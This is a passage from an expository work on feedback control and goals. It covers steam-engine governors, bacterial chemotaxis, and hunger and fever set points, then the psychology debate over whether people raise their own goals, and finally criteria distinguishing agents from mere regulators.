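Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and the speed is in radians per second. The table gives the result for arms 30 cm long. Its last column depends on how the builder connected the arms to the valve.

| Angle of the arms | Revolutions per minute | Looms the steam can drive |
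|---|---|---|
| 50° | 68 | 8 |
| 45° | 65 | 10 |
| 40° | 62 | 12 |

With ten looms connected, this engine settles at 65 revolutions per minute. If it ran faster, it would get too little steam for ten looms and slow down, and if it ran slower, it would get too much and speed up. A mechanic could make it settle at 62 by adjusting the linkage so that the valve passes ten looms' worth of steam when the arms are at 40°.

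Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that the governor does not hold the engine at any one speed. With twelve looms, the engine in the table settles at 62. It has to slow down because the valve opens further only if the arms drop, and the arms drop only if the spindle slows. The engineer C. W. Siemens made the same point in *On Uniform Rotation* (1866). Weinberger concludes that the governor matches the supply of steam to the load, and that the "desired speed" in textbook equations does not correspond to anything inside the governor.

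The figures in the table support this. If steam is measured by the number of looms it can drive, they fit the rule

steam = 10 + (65 − speed) × 2/3,

which makes 65 look like the target. But they fit this rule equally well:

steam = 12 + (62 − speed) × 2/3.

Both rules give the same amount of steam at every speed, so the engine's behavior can't show that one rather than the other describes the real target.

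Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that it does, because the valve uses the angle as an indicator of speed, and Hutson agrees. Even if Bechtel is right, the angle gives the governor only a sensed value. A target would represent the speed the engine ought to have.

Some later governors do return an engine to one speed. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described several in *On Governors* (1868), and called devices like Watt's "moderators" to mark the difference. In one that Fleeming Jenkin invented, a spinning piece rubs against a loose wheel and pushes it one way, while a hanging weight pulls it the other way. The friction increases with speed. While it is stronger than the weight, the wheel keeps turning and tightens a brake. While it is weaker, the wheel turns back and loosens the brake. The wheel therefore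 comes to rest at only one speed,

V = V1 + W/F,

where V1 is the lowest speed at which the governor acts, W is the pull of the weight, and F is the extra friction for each unit of extra speed. If V1 is 100 revolutions per minute and each further revolution adds one unit of friction, a weight of 5 units holds the engine at 105, whatever the load, and a weight of 6 units holds it at 106.

Adjusting the weight changes the engine's speed, and the wheel compares two forces, but the weight does not store a speed. Maxwell notes that the final speed depends partly on the condition of the rubbing surfaces, so the same weight can hold the engine at a different speed once the surfaces wear.

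### How bacteria return to the same activity

Jenkin's governor uses integral action, because the brake keeps tightening as long as the engine is too fast. Weinberger holds that integral controllers, unlike Watt's governor, must somehow keep track of their set point internally. The bacterium *E. coli* casts doubt on this claim.

A bacterium finds food by tumbling, which Powers took as his model for reorganization. This method works in both poor and rich surroundings only if the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling after any lasting change. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a textbook chapter, states that the cell does this across concentrations that differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

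Active receptors on the cell's surface make it tumble. When an attractant such as a nutrient arrives, some receptors become inactive, and the cell tumbles less. Two enzymes then slowly restore the activity. One of them, CheR, attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active. The other, CheB, removes methyl groups. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that the activity will return to the same level if CheR always works at full speed and CheB acts only on active receptors. In the simplest version of their model,

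rate of change of methyl groups = R − B × A / (K + A).

A is the receptor activity, R is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, B is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half that rate. The number of methyl groups stops changing when

A = K × R / (B − R).

The attractant concentration does not appear in this result, so the activity settles at the same level whether there is a little attractant or a lot.

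If K is 10, R is 1 and B is 3, the steady activity is 5. If attractant cuts the activity to 2.5, CheB removes only 0.6 methyl groups a second while CheR still adds 1. The receptors gain methyl groups until the activity is back at 5. They keep the extra ones for as long as the attractant remains, so the number of methyl groups acts as a running total of past errors, which makes this integral feedback.

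The same equation can also be written as

rate of change = (B − R) × (A* − A) / (K + A),

where A* is the steady activity. In this form it has a target, A*, and an error, A* − A. Barkai and Leibler themselves write that the activity is "continuously compared to a reference" value. But both equations describe the same chemistry, and the cell contains no substance whose amount represents A*. It contains two enzymes that work against each other, and A* is the activity at which their rates happen to be equal.

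A cell with more CheR should therefore return to a higher rate of tumbling. To test this, Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, engineered bacteria so that a chemical in the surroundings controlled how much CheR each cell made. They then filmed the cells through a microscope before and after adding enough attractant to saturate the receptors. The textbook chapter gives these values, read from their graphs. A precision of 1 means the cells returned exactly to their earlier tumbling rate.

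| CheR, compared with normal cells | Tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 times | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 times | 0.35 | 13 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 times | 0.40 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 times | 0.50 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 3.3 times | 0.50 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 4.5 times | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 5.7 times | 0.65 | 1 | 0.98 |

As the amount of CheR varied nearly fifteenfold, the rate of tumbling more than tripled and the time to adapt fell from 22 minutes to one, but the precision stayed within 20% of 1, with no clear trend. This is good evidence that a cell can return to a level without storing it, because the level changed with the amount of CheR, an enzyme that attaches methyl groups.

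The model is exact only if the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors depends on nothing but their activity, and this is not true of every strain. *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis* reports that in bacteria with a single type of receptor, the rate fell sharply as methyl groups accumulated.

### Hunger and body weight

Byrnes argues that feedback in the brain seldom looks like an engineer's diagram, using the example of the AgRP/NPY neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that helps control hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites these neurons, while a hormone from a full gut and leptin from fat cells both inhibit them. When active, the neurons make a person more tolerant of pain, reduce the energy spent keeping warm, and make eating more attractive. They probably also contribute to the conscious feeling of hunger.

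This is feedback, since eating quiets the cells that promote eating. The target is harder to identify, because the neurons may respond the same way in a thin person with a full stomach as in a fat person with an empty one, so no single state of the body corresponds to zero error. A defender of comparators could call the cells' normal level of activity the target, but that level depends on how sensitive the cells are to each hormone, much as the governor's speed depends on its linkage.

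Researchers who study body weight have several terms for what such feedback achieves. *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a set point from a settling point, which is where a quantity comes to rest given what flows in and out. Weinberger's bathtub example illustrates a settling point. With the tap running and the drain open, the water rises until its pressure pushes it out as fast as it comes in.

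Weight could settle in the same way. Suppose a woman uses 30 kilocalories a day for each kilogram she weighs and eats 2,400 a day. Her weight will settle at 80 kg. If she diets for a month and then eats as before, it will go back to 80 kg, even though nothing in her body has that weight as a target. Regaining weight after a diet therefore does not by itself show that she has a set point.

A lasting change is more informative. Suppose she starts a job that uses 300 extra kilocalories a day, and stays in it for years.

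| Assumption | How her eating responds | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Settling point | It does not change | 70 kg |
| Feedback from fat cells | She eats 20 kilocalories more for each kilogram lost | 74 kg |
| Settling range | It does not change above 75 kg, but increases greatly below that | Just under 75 kg |
| Set point | It increases until her weight is back to 80 kg | 80 kg |

Sennesh and colleagues use "settling range" to mean a band within which the body allows a quantity to drift. The effect of leptin on the hunger neurons counts against a pure settling point, because losing fat removes something that inhibits hunger, but it does not show that the body defends one particular weight. In the second row, the woman eats 4,000 kilocalories minus 20 for each kilogram she weighs. This rule does not include 80 kg, which is only her starting weight.

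### Fever and allostasis

Body temperature is a better candidate for a set point, as fever shows. A runner at 38.5 °C on a hot day sweats and looks for shade, but a patient at the same temperature whose fever is still rising shivers and wants a blanket. If the infection only added heat, as running does, the patient would sweat too. Instead the patient's body works to get hotter, so the infection has changed the temperature that the body defends.

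The change depends on prostaglandin E2, a chemical signal that the body makes during an infection and that acts on the hypothalamus. Aspirin blocks its production and brings a fever down, but has little effect on a healthy person's temperature. So a signal can change the defended temperature alone, as turning the dial does on a thermostat.

Fever does not prove that any cell stores a target temperature. Suppose that some nerve cells promote heat loss and become more active as the body warms, while others promote heat production and become more active as it cools. The body's temperature will settle where their effects cancel out. A chemical that made the heat-loss cells less responsive would raise that temperature, say, to 39 °C, and the body would shiver until it got there, even though no cell stored that value.

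Sennesh and colleagues think shifts of this kind are normal. They favour the theory of allostasis, in which the brain anticipates the body's needs and prepares for them instead of waiting for errors. In a resting person, a reflex slows the heart if blood pressure rises. During a ball game the muscles need more blood, so heart rate and blood pressure have to rise together, and the brain must override the reflex. Similarly, Weinberger notes that insulin increases before a meal.

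Allostasis is a good reason to doubt that the body has fixed set points, but it still needs targets. Sennesh and colleagues replace the fixed value with a "reference trajectory", the course that the body's state should follow over time. They propose that the brain favours courses that use energy efficiently. This explains why blood pressure should rise during a game, but it makes efficiency the standard, and that standard needs a source, as a fixed value does.

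### The marble in the bowl

If a target can be a property of how a system's parts work together, then a marble in a bowl seems to have one, because it rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom when someone pushes it aside. Anyone who credits *E. coli* with a target but not the marble has to explain the difference.

One suggested test is whether a system recovers fully from a lasting disturbance. The marble fails, because a steady sideways push equal to a tenth of its weight holds it about 10 cm from the bottom of a bowl with a one-metre radius of curvature. The bacterium passes, since its activity returns to its old level even though the attractant is still there. But the test also rules out Watt's governor and the earlier furnace loop, which never quite reaches the target on its dial.

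Another is to look at energy. The marble returns using only the energy of the push, which is why the 1943 classification would call its movement passive. The governor controls energy from a boiler, and *E. coli* keeps adding and removing methyl groups even when its surroundings are constant. Physicists can test for this difference because, in a system at equilibrium, the size of the spontaneous fluctuations predicts the response to a small push. A mismatch means an energy supply is driving the system. *Multiple sources of slow activity fluctuations in a bacterial chemosensory network* used this principle on single *E. coli* cells and found both equilibrium fluctuations and driven ones. However, the bathtub also depends on a constant supply, and few people would say it has a target depth.

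A more promising test is whether the system has a sensor that could be wrong. Hutson suggests that a part counts as a representation if its information can be separated from its physical form. The governor's arms move the valve by force, but an electronic speedometer and a motor could do the same job. The arms can also give a false reading. If a belt slips and the spindle turns too slowly, the engine will run too fast. In *E. coli*, CheB serves as the sensor because it acts only on active receptors. The textbook chapter calculates that if it also acted on inactive ones, the exact return would disappear unless the enzyme levels happened to suit the concentrations involved. The marble's position cannot be misread, because it directly determines the force on the marble, and the same is true of the depth of the bath.

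Having a sensor does not show that a system stores a target. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) proposes a standard for a similar question, whether a system has a model of its surroundings or only looks to an observer as if it does. Under this standard, the claim that it has a model is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions. The same standard can be applied to targets. If a thermostat stores the value 20, it should have a part that someone could change to make the room settle at 18, without changing anything else about how the thermostat works.

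An experimenter could look for a stored target by changing one part of the system at a time and measuring where the system settles, how strongly it resists a disturbance and how quickly it recovers. Changing a part that stores a target should affect only where the system settles.

| System | Can a false reading mislead it? | Does one part change only where it settles? |
|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes, the position of the bowl |
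| Bath with the tap running | No | No, a wider drain also makes it settle faster |
| *E. coli* | Yes | No, CheR also changes the time to adapt |
| Watt's governor | Yes | Roughly, the linkage |
| Thermostat with a dial | Yes | Yes, the dial |

The marble passes the second test because sliding the bowl 10 cm to the left moves the marble's resting place by the same distance and changes nothing else. The experiment therefore identifies a stored target only in systems that also have a sensor. *E. coli* has a sensor but apparently no separate target. CheR is only one part, but in Barkai and Leibler's equation, changing K or B would also alter both the steady activity and the speed of recovery. Watt's governor falls in between, because its linkage can be adjusted almost like a dial, but each setting gives a different speed for every load.

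So the first step of the regress argument is false if it means that every loop compares its reading with a stored value. But something still had to determine where the system settles. For the marble, it was whoever shaped and placed the bowl. For *E. coli*, it was the genes that determine how much of each enzyme the cell makes and how fast the enzymes work.

The difference matters more when loops are stacked. Barkai and Leibler point out that a cell could change its steady activity over a longer period by making more or less of an enzyme, so a higher loop could in principle control a lower one by adjusting the enzyme level. But each change would also alter how quickly the lower loop recovers, and would take as long as the cell needs to make or break down the enzyme. In Powers's hierarchy, the targets for an arm change many times in a single reach. Such a hierarchy needs loops whose targets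 can change while the loops stay the same, even though a single loop can work without a stored target.

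## Experiments on whether people raise their own targets

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Albert Bandura thought feedback loops could not fully explain human motivation, because people can raise their own targets. A runner who has just managed 10 kilometres for the first time may decide to try 12 next, but a thermostat that has warmed a room to 20 degrees doesn't turn its own dial up to 22. Followers of Powers replied that the runner's new target comes from a higher loop with its own error. Psychologists have tested the two positions since the early 1980s, usually by having people repeat a task and state a goal before each attempt.

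### Discrepancy production

Psychologists in this dispute call the error a "discrepancy". Locke (1991), in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, argued that people act because they create discrepancies, not because they reduce them. If the runner's goal was 10 kilometres, no discrepancy remained at the end of the run. Choosing 12 as the next goal created one for training to reduce. A theory that starts with the discrepancy leaves out the step that creates it.

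Locke also pointed out that if people mainly wanted to get rid of discrepancies, they could lower every goal to match what they had already done, or have no goals at all. People seldom do either, whereas the thermostat described earlier had a target that followed its readings, and the house went cold.

This is a good argument against control theory as Locke read it, in which people find errors unpleasant and want them gone. It is weaker against Powers's version, because a loop in his hierarchy, like a thermostat, cannot change its own target. His theory therefore explains why people don't lower every goal, but it still has to explain why they raise some.

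Bandura's explanation relies on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a particular task. In *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation* (1991), he says that people monitor what they do, judge it against personal standards and react with feelings about themselves. Reaching a goal makes them more confident, and they generally choose a harder one. In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), Bandura and Locke call choosing a harder goal "proactive discrepancy production" and hold that it works together with discrepancy reduction. They therefore accept that people use feedback to reach their goals, but deny that this explains where those goals come from.

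### The reply from control theory

Klein (1991), in *Control Theory and Understanding Motivated Behavior*, answered Locke in the same issue of the journal. He imagined a salesperson who has to sell $100,000 worth of goods in three months but sells only $20,000 in the first. To make up the shortfall, the salesperson aims to sell $40,000 in each of the next two months, and so to make ten new contacts a week. If the plan was to sell the same amount each month, the monthly target has risen from about $33,000 to $40,000, but only because a higher loop has an error. The salesperson could also remove that error by accepting a quota of $60,000, but wants to meet the original quota to earn a bonus that would help buy a house for the family.

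The same idea applies to goals that rise after a success. Suppose the runner reaches every new goal, and an upper loop sets the next one. The table compares two such loops with the case of no upper loop, where the runner repeats the last distance.

| Upper loop | First new goal | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 km | 10 km | 10 km | 10 km |
| Senses the distance run, has a target of 20 km, and adds half the remaining gap each time | 15 km | 17.5 km | 18.75 km | 19.99 km |
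| Senses the improvement since the last run and has a target of 2 km | 12 km | 14 km | 16 km | 30 km |

A runner's goals can keep rising even when the top target in the hierarchy never changes. Someone who saw only the goals in the last two rows would think the runner creates a new discrepancy after every success. But in the second row, the upper loop's error halves with each run, and in the third, the goals rise without limit while the upper target stays at 2 km. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier had proposed a loop that senses the rate of progress, though they used it to explain why people feel good or bad about how they are doing.

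Locke had expected this reply and objected that a hierarchy of goals only pushes the problem back a step. Klein partly agreed. He put abstract principles, such as moral ones, at the top of the hierarchy and admitted that control theory may not explain where they come from. He added that no other theory of work motivation does either.

Locke thought that people acquire their ideas through experience and thought, and that they need goals to live. He rejected inherited goals because human activities vary so much within and between cultures. That variation is evidence against an inherited wish to run marathons, but not against inherited targets for body temperature or water, because people could learn different activities to meet the same targets. A runner who chooses 12 kilometres over 11 or 15 must also have some basis for the choice, which Locke's account does not identify.

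Klein also doubted that people raise their goals as regularly as Bandura believed, since they often say "good enough" and turn to something else. Researchers gave people difficult goals and found that their performance improved. Klein argued that researchers wouldn't have needed to assign such goals if people naturally set them. But people might set some challenging goals for themselves and still do better with one assigned by an experimenter.

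### How often people aim higher

In *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*, Phillips, Hollenbeck and Ilgen (1996) had participants work through several trials of four intellectual tasks, solving as many or as few problems as they liked. Setting a goal above past performance was "not uncommon", even after long experience of the tasks. This counts against any version of control theory in which people steadily close the gap between their goals and their past performance.

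Such a gap can arise when people raise their goals or when they fall short of goals they keep. Someone who solves 12 problems and then aims for 15 has a gap of 3, but so does someone who solves only 9 and keeps a goal of 12. Phillips and colleagues separated these "goal-driven" and "performance-driven" gaps and found both kinds. A person's need for achievement, expectation of success, and belief that the task would lead to something else they wanted all helped to predict the gaps, but not equally well in every task.

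Far more studies have measured whether people change a goal after succeeding or failing. Theobald, Lin and colleagues reviewed 28 of them in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?* (2025). People generally raised or kept their goals after success and lowered them after failure. The further above or below the goal they performed, the more they changed it. This correlation averaged 0.51 across 29 results and ranged from 0.08 to 0.83.

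Theobald and colleagues take the direction of these changes as support for Bandura's theory. But people can raise a goal without setting it above their past performance. Suppose someone always moves the goal halfway towards the last score. With a goal of 10 and a score of 14, the next goal is 12, which is above the old goal but below the score. After a score of 6, the next goal is 8. This person raises the goal after every success and lowers it after every failure, yet produces no discrepancy, because the goal only follows performance, as a forecast would. Phillips and colleagues compared the new goal with past performance, which is closer to what Bandura claimed.

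The size of the correlation is also hard to interpret. Researchers usually measure success as performance minus the old goal, and the change in goal as the new goal minus the old goal. An unusually high old goal therefore lowers both measures. Even if performance, old goal and new goal varied independently and by the same amount, the two measures would have a correlation of 0.5.

Experiments that control the feedback avoid this problem. In *The role of feedback, causal attributions, and self-efficacy in goal revision*, Tolli and Schmidt (2008) devised the feedback people received about how well they were solving anagrams. Good feedback increased people's confidence, which led to higher goals, and bad feedback did the opposite. This is better evidence that believing they have succeeded causes people to aim higher, partly by raising their confidence.

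### When failure raises a goal

Theobald and colleagues interpret control theory as predicting the reverse, that people ease off after success and aim higher after failure. They think this pattern is likely when separate attempts count toward a fixed total. Suppose a student has ten days to summarize 70 pages and plans to do seven a day. If she does only four on the first day, she then needs to do about 7.3 a day. If she does 16, she can slow down to six a day. A student who learns 30 French words a day has no fixed total to reach, so she may try for more after an easy day.

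Few researchers have studied tasks of the first kind. *A control systems conceptualization of the goal-setting and changing process* (Campion and Lord, 1982), one of the earliest studies of goal revision, followed students through a series of exams that counted towards a course grade. When students missed the grade they wanted, a significant proportion aimed higher in the next exam. Students also lowered their goals for the whole course, but usually only after failing repeatedly. A hierarchy would produce this pattern if its upper target changed more slowly than its lower ones.

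People's reasons for doing a task matter too. Among the studies that Theobald and colleagues reviewed, people who were exercising or saving money raised their goals markedly after success and lowered them less after failure. People solving anagrams lowered their goals markedly after failure and hardly raised them after success. In another study, some people for whom a goal was very important raised it after failing. These results fit the idea that something above the goal affects how people revise it. They don't show that it is a feedback loop, because a rating of how much someone values exercise does not identify a controlled variable or its target.

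### Confidence and effort

Bandura and the control theorists have argued most about whether confidence helps people perform. Suppose a student wants 80% in an exam. If she took it today she would get 65%, but she believes she would get 75%. The error that drives her studying is then 5 points instead of 15, so she may study too little. Her confidence distorts the loop's reading, as the ovens did when they warmed the thermostat in the earlier example.

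Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001) tested this prediction in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*. They used Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from the computer's response to each guess. They had 56 people play repeatedly and compared each person's games with one another. A player who was more confident than usual before a game tended to do worse in it. Yet in Vancouver's Mastermind studies, players who were more confident on average also did better on average, with a correlation of 0.54. Both can be true if skilled players are generally more confident, but any player gets careless when unusually sure of winning.

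In the first experiment, players also did worse in games for which they had stated higher goals, which neither theory predicted. In a second experiment, with 185 people, the researchers assigned the goals themselves. Higher assigned goals improved performance, and more confident people were more willing to accept a difficult goal. But higher stated goals were still associated with worse performance.

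In *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver suspects that players reported the scores they expected to achieve because they did not want to look silly by naming a goal far from their recent scores. If so, the researchers recorded forecasts instead of targets. The same could happen in any study that relies on stated goals, and most of the evidence that people raise their goals after success comes from such studies. Powers's test would help distinguish targets from forecasts. If an experimenter secretly removed three of the problems a person had finished, someone with a target of 12 should solve three more to replace them, whereas someone who had only predicted 12 would have no reason to.

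Bandura and Locke replied that nine meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that confidence improves performance. They cited the large body of research on goal setting as evidence that personal goals do too. The meta-analyses are strong evidence about how confident people compare with less confident people, but much weaker evidence about what extra confidence does to one person. In Yeo and Neal (2006), *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, people practised an air traffic control task, and each person again did worse when more confident. Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues later found a negative effect in an experiment that compared different people. Confidence reduced motivation and the quality of work on each task, although people took on more tasks, apparently because they put less into each.

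Vancouver acknowledges that the effect within one person is weak, but these studies make it hard to maintain that confidence always helps. They provide less evidence about where targets come from. The student's misplaced confidence changes what she senses, not the mark she wants, and both sides agree that confident people accept and choose harder goals.

### Bandura's complaints and Vancouver's answers

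In 2012 Bandura published a 36-page editorial listing 20 criticisms of four papers by Vancouver and his colleagues. Vancouver replied that 15 were false or mostly false and five were true but trivial. The table lists the main criticisms.

| Complaint | Vancouver's answer |
|---|---|
| The Mastermind pattern changes at random, so players cannot judge their ability | The method of solving it stays the same, and confident players did do better on average |
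| The game is guesswork | Players differ in skill, and each response gives them information for the next guess |
| The researchers dropped players who guessed the pattern at once | They dropped those games, which were pure luck, and kept the players |
| They never measured the discrepancies that players perceived | The theory does not require people to be aware of discrepancies |
| A 2002 paper removed the goal from the loop | It removed a question about goals, and the players still had them |
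| A 2008 paper used a vague goal, "do your best" | That was the goal for the whole session; each small task had a definite one |
| A 2006 paper on exams used outdated software | New software changes the p-value from .046 to .051 and leaves the size of the effect the same |

Most of these answers are convincing. On the last point, Bandura reported that none of 25 reanalysed models showed confidence harming performance, but Vancouver notes that only two of them tested for that. Vancouver was mainly looking for evidence that confident students plan to study less, and that effect remained with the new software.

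Vancouver gives two complaints too little weight. First, people can hardly improve at these games in a short session, whereas Bandura's theory is largely about people who build on what they have achieved. Vancouver accepts that further experiments would have to test whether his results extend to such cases. Second, although a loop may run without awareness, the studies still infer its error from performance instead of measuring it. In one 2002 experiment, researchers came closer to measuring it by counting moves that contradicted what the computer had already told the player.

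Vancouver (2005), in *The depth of history and explanation as benefit and bane*, traces much of the disagreement to different levels of explanation. "She decided to aim higher" and "a higher loop had an error" could describe the same event, just as "the room was cold" and "the error opened the gas valve" do. This would reconcile the theories if the control theorist could identify the higher loop, but otherwise the loop description adds nothing to the ordinary one.

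### Models that raise their goals

Anyone who builds a computer model has to specify where each goal comes from. Charles Scherbaum and Vancouver tested such a model in 2010 in *If we produce discrepancies, then how?*, which appears in the publications of Ohio University's Laboratory for the Study of Self-Regulation. The title's question is a fair challenge to Bandura, who describes people raising their goals but gives no mechanism precise enough to run on a computer.

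If a hierarchy of loops can reproduce the way people raise their goals, then discrepancy production requires only feedback. The rising goals come from a higher loop, like the runner's goals in the table. But the modeller still has to supply the higher loop's target, whether a distance of 20 km or an improvement of 2 km, so a successful model would show only that loops can generate intermediate targets.

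Wang and Mukhopadhyay (2014), in *The Dynamics of Goal Revision*, derived four principles from earlier research and built them into a cybernetic model of how people update their goals. One principle is "aspiration maximization". The model can be used to calculate how far a goal will rise under given conditions, but it assumes that people tend to aim high.

Gee, Neal and Vancouver (2018), in *A formal model of goal revision in approach and avoidance contexts*, model goal revision as starting from the performance a person expects and adjusting the goal up or down according to the person's taste for risk. They expected that taste to depend on personality and on how the goal is framed. They tested the model on 60 people who set and revised goals in an air traffic control simulation.

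Suppose someone always aims two points above their expected score. At first they expect 10 and aim for 12. With practice the expected score rises to 14, so the goal rises to 16. The goal rises only because the person's skill does, and if practice stopped helping, it would stay at 16. The person needs a taste for risk but no target for improvement, so rising goals are not by themselves evidence of a higher loop with such a target.

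### Results that would favour each side

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the supposed higher target directly. Suppose people solve puzzles in rounds, and anyone who solves 20 in a round wins a prize. If their goals depend on a higher loop that controls whether they get the prize, they should raise their goals to 20 and no further. Those who learn that the prize now requires 25 should raise their goals again. Those who are given the prize regardless of their scores should stop caring about their scores. Control theorists would have strong support if they predicted these results beforehand and the changes in people's goals matched the changes in the requirement. This would show that the goal of 20 came from the prize, but not why people want the prize.

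Locke and Bandura's view would gain support if people kept raising their goals after getting the prize, when practice no longer improved their scores and nobody else would see them. The experimenter would also have to check that people worked harder to reach the new goals, since the goals might otherwise just be forecasts of their scores.

A control theorist could still say that these people have a higher-level target for getting better at things. Klein complained that no result can refute Locke's kind of theory because its supporters modify it to fit, and adding a target after seeing the results would invite the same complaint. But an experiment could test for this target. If people control how much they are improving in general, those who make rapid progress at chess that week should set lower goals for the puzzles, and those whose chess gets worse should set higher ones. If progress at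 chess made no difference, the control theorist would have to find another variable that did, or accept that "a target for getting better" is only another name for raising one's goals.

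## What would separate an agent from an elaborate regulator

Most people would call a thermostat a regulator and a fox looking for food an agent. A two-level autopilot is harder to place. Suppose its upper loop keeps an aeroplane heading due east by setting the target for a lower loop, which controls how far the wings tilt. The upper loop sets 1.5 degrees of tilt for each degree off course, so an error of 10 degrees produces a target of 15 degrees. The lower loop then moves the control surfaces until the wings reach that tilt.

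Both machines count as regulators under two criteria already described, self-maintenance and the ability to compare actions the system has not taken. Other proposals classify the autopilot differently, and some theorists doubt that the distinction between agents and regulators is a fact about the system.

### Depth of structure

Babcock and McShea argue in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) that agency grows with the number and depth of the guiding structures inside a system. Their theory starts from goal-directedness, which they recognize by persistence, a tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity, a tendency to find that path from different starting points. They explain both by a "field", a larger structure that surrounds a thing and guides it wherever it goes.

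The main example is a dung beetle, which has to move away from a dung pile before other beetles steal its ball of dung. It climbs over stones, pushes through grass and returns to its course, guided by polarized light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer navigate away from the pile. The beetle needs its brain to respond to the light, but its direction comes only from the light.

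By this definition, a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom, but it has almost no agency, because nothing inside the rock guides anything else. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who are both moving away from a beach. A current is dragging one out to sea, while the other is escaping from noisy children. Only the second is acting as an agent, because the desire for quiet, a state of the swimmer's own brain, is guiding the muscles.

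On this account, a thermostat would have very little agency because it has hardly any levels. The autopilot would have somewhat more, because one of its loops guides another. A fox has many more levels, and separate hierarchies for hunting, keeping warm, healing and so on. Adding loops can therefore make a system more of an agent, whoever set its top target.

Measuring agency by depth alone gives odd results. A chain of a thousand thermostats that set each other's dials would be far deeper than a bacterium, yet it would control only one room. Babcock and McShea partly allow for this by calling the link between depth and agency a heuristic. They say that many levels make a high degree of agency likely but don't guarantee it. Something other than depth must then explain why the chain has so little agency. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* counts purposes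 instead. It gives simple organisms a score of 1 because the inherited drive for fitness is their only "purpose goal". On a count like this, the chain's depth would not raise its score.

It is also unclear what has to contain what. A field surrounds the thing it guides, but the autopilot's heading circuit may sit next to its tilt circuit on the same board, and the autopilot's agency should not depend on their layout. Babcock and McShea's definition of control, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is more useful here. A controls B if changes in A reliably produce changes in B, so the heading circuit controls the tilt circuit wherever it sits.

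Babcock and McShea conclude, surprisingly, that a bacterium has more agency when there is no food nearby, although it then wanders aimlessly and will starve. When the concentration of food varies from place to place, the food partly determines which way the bacterium goes, but when the concentration is uniform, only the bacterium's internal workings determine its path. By the same reasoning, an autopilot would gain agency if its compass failed. Babcock and McShea accept this consequence and argue that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency. Their measure therefore describes how much of a system's behaviour comes from inside it, not how well the system pursues a goal.

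### Layers that supervise other layers

The psychologist Michael Tomasello also describes agency as layered, but distinguishes the layers by what they do. OpenEvo's *Tomasello's Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* lists five steps, starting with animals that move but are not agents. Tomasello's 2022 book *The Evolution of Agency* illustrates each step with a kind of animal.

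| Step | Example | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Animate actor | A simple worm | Movement and feeding, without a goal |
| Goal-directed agent | A lizard | A feedback loop with a goal, and the ability to go ahead or hold back |
| Intentional agent | A squirrel | An executive layer that compares possible actions before the animal acts |
| Rational agent | A great ape | A further layer that monitors the executive layer's decisions |
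| Normative agent | A human | Goals and standards that people share |

The thermostat has the loop that the second step requires, but it can't decide to hold back. The autopilot has two layers, but neither is an executive layer in Tomasello's sense. The heading loop calculates one tilt from one error and never compares that tilt with an alternative. A fox would probably count as an intentional agent because it is a mammal. On this view, stacking loops produces a more advanced agent only if the upper layer evaluates what the lower one might do.

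This difference should show in behaviour. Suppose a fox sees food behind a wire fence that has a gap five metres to the left. A fox that only reduces its distance from the food will press against the wire, while one that compares routes can start by walking away from the food, towards the gap. The experimenter would have to watch the first attempt, because a fox without an executive layer might find the gap later by trial and error.

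Testing for the next layer is harder. An experimenter could hide food under one of two cups, sometimes while the animal watches, and let the animal peek before choosing. An animal that monitors its own decisions should peek more often when it has not seen where the food went. But a simpler animal could learn the rule "peek unless you saw the food", so this result would be weaker evidence.

Tomasello's steps describe how behaviour is organized, so a machine could in principle reach all of them. Flint's third self-driving car, which simulates many plans before it moves, already does what the executive layer does. Anyone who thinks the car is still only a regulator needs a further criterion.

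### Targets that a system can revise

The ability to change goals might separate an agent from an elaborate regulator. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (Butterfield, 2012) discusses the cosmologist George Ellis's distinction between feedback control with fixed goals and feedback control in which the system selects its goals based on experience, according to some standard of fitness.

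The thermostat belongs to the first kind. So does the autopilot. Its tilt target changes from moment to moment, but its heading stays east until a pilot changes it, even if there is a mountain in the way. A fox that meets a fierce dog at a henhouse, by contrast, may give up on hens and hunt rabbits instead.

In Butterfield's simple mathematical model, a fixed goal is a constant, while a selected goal is a function of everything that has happened so far to the individual and its surroundings. Each individual changes state at random until it reaches its current goal, and then stays there. Butterfield admits that the model leaves out feedback, but thinks a fuller version could include it.

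The formula is broader than Ellis's description. It requires only that the goal depend on the past, so it would include the thermostat that set its target to the average of its own readings. Ellis also requires a standard for selecting goals. The averaging thermostat has none, so its target could fall to freezing with the weather. The fox has a standard, because being bitten hurts and going without food makes it hungry, but it did not select that standard. Even a system that revises its goals needs something fixed, at least for a time, to determine which revisions to keep.

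In a 1969 paper on cybernetics in the behavioural sciences, Gordon Pask tried to widen the concept of a goal by distinguishing "taciturn" systems from "language-oriented" ones. An observer has to discover or declare the goal of a taciturn system. A language-oriented system can adopt a goal that someone describes to it, and can describe its own goals in the same language.

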